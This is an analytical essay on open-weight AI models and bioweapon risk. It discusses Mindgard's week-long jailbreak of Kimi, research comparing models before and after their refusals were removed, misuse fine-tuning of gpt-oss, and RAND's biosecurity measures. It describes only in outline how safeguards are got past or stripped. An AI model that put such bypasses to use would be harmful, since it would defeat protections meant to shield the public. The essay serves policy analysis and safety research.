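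News coverage often mistakes a model's compliance with harmful requests for the ability to answer them correctly. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced what the article calls dangerous material on bioweapons and other subjects. The article does not mention anyone checking whether the material was correct. The test is also weak evidence about models with their safeguards removed, because Mindgard used a jailbreak, and jailbroken models behave differently.

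Amodei writes that Chinese developers can come within a few months of the American frontier by training on the outputs of American models. This agrees with the published estimates of the lag, but those cover general ability and hacking. A four-month figure comes from hacking tests, so it would not support a politician's claim that anyone will be able to download today's best help with bioweapons in four months.

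### Releases that nobody can recall or watch

The argument for restricting open weights doesn't depend on a study that proves large uplift, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Withholding a safe model delays a useful product, but the effects of releasing a dangerous one could last as long as anyone keeps the file. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence of safety before releasing weights, even if the danger is unlikely.

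Tse and colleagues propose judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning, and setting its danger threshold at a lower level of released ability than a closed model's. It is hard to say how much lower. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse, most of the gain on dangerous questions came from removing refusals. So the threshold for biology might need to be only a little lower if a regulator already ignores refusals in its tests, but it would have to be very much lower if the regulator counts a refusal as safety.

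Anthropic could report the misuse of Claude only because it saw the conversations. A developer has no such record when someone runs its open-weight model on a private machine with the safeguards removed. The lack of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare. This difference in monitoring can also make a developer that finds and reports misuse look worse than one that has no way to detect it.

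### What open weights have made possible

Most of what anyone outside the companies knows about models with their safeguards removed comes from researchers who could download the weights. This is a strong argument for open weights, though their defenders seldom make it about biology in particular. Dombrowski and colleagues could compare eleven models before and after removing their refusals only because Meta and Alibaba had published the weights. No outsider could have done the same with Claude, whose weights are not public. NTIA likewise considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for the most thorough kind.

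This is a better argument for publishing some models than for publishing the most capable ones. Much of the research on removing refusals used small or old models, and its main findings would probably have been the same without the newest releases. Developers could also give the weights of a stronger model only to vetted researchers, an option that NTIA describes. But the developer would then choose who examines its model, and researchers without the right connections may never get access.

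Defenders of open weights can also correctly point out that, after three years of warnings, nobody has shown that a model with its safeguards removed helps anyone do biological work. People who want to limit a useful technology should have to give reasons. But no published trial has tested for this effect directly, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

1a3orn argues that the benefits of open models should be weighed too. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn suggests that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. One commenter objected that the worst case is a pandemic, which could kill millions. The commenter also thought that models good enough to help substantially with curing cancer would probably help with weapons. If so, the largest benefits and the largest risks would come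 from the same models, and neither alone could settle whether to publish them.

### Measures that work whatever the model

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026), published in August with Steph Guerra as lead author, puts only part of the burden of defense on the models. According to the press release, AI is lowering the barriers that have kept biological attacks out of reach for most people. However, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". The two statements are compatible, but quoting only one would give a misleading picture of RAND's view.

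The strategy has nine measures. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each group would fare against someone at home running a model with its safeguards removed.

| Measures | Number | Against a stripped model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models | 3 | Weak once the person has the weights |
| Screening orders and customers for biological materials | 1 | Unaffected |
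| Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | Unaffected |
| Monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs | 2 | Little to monitor, though other warning signs remain |

Four of the nine would work equally well whether the attacker used a stripped model, a closed model or a textbook. This is close to what 1a3orn wanted in a 2023 essay, which compares biological weapons with nuclear ones, where governments control refined uranium but don't censor physics textbooks. People who disagree about open weights could therefore agree on most of this list.

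The dispute over weights still matters because the four measures may fail or arrive late. RAND cautions that some safeguards will take years to build, and that several lose their effect if the US acts alone. It also argues against waiting until the risks are undeniable, which is roughly what a standard of demonstrated harm would require. RAND's strategy also depends on the attacker. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone amateur, but a well-funded group can work around such barriers, so for that group RAND relies more on detection and on raising the cost of an attack.
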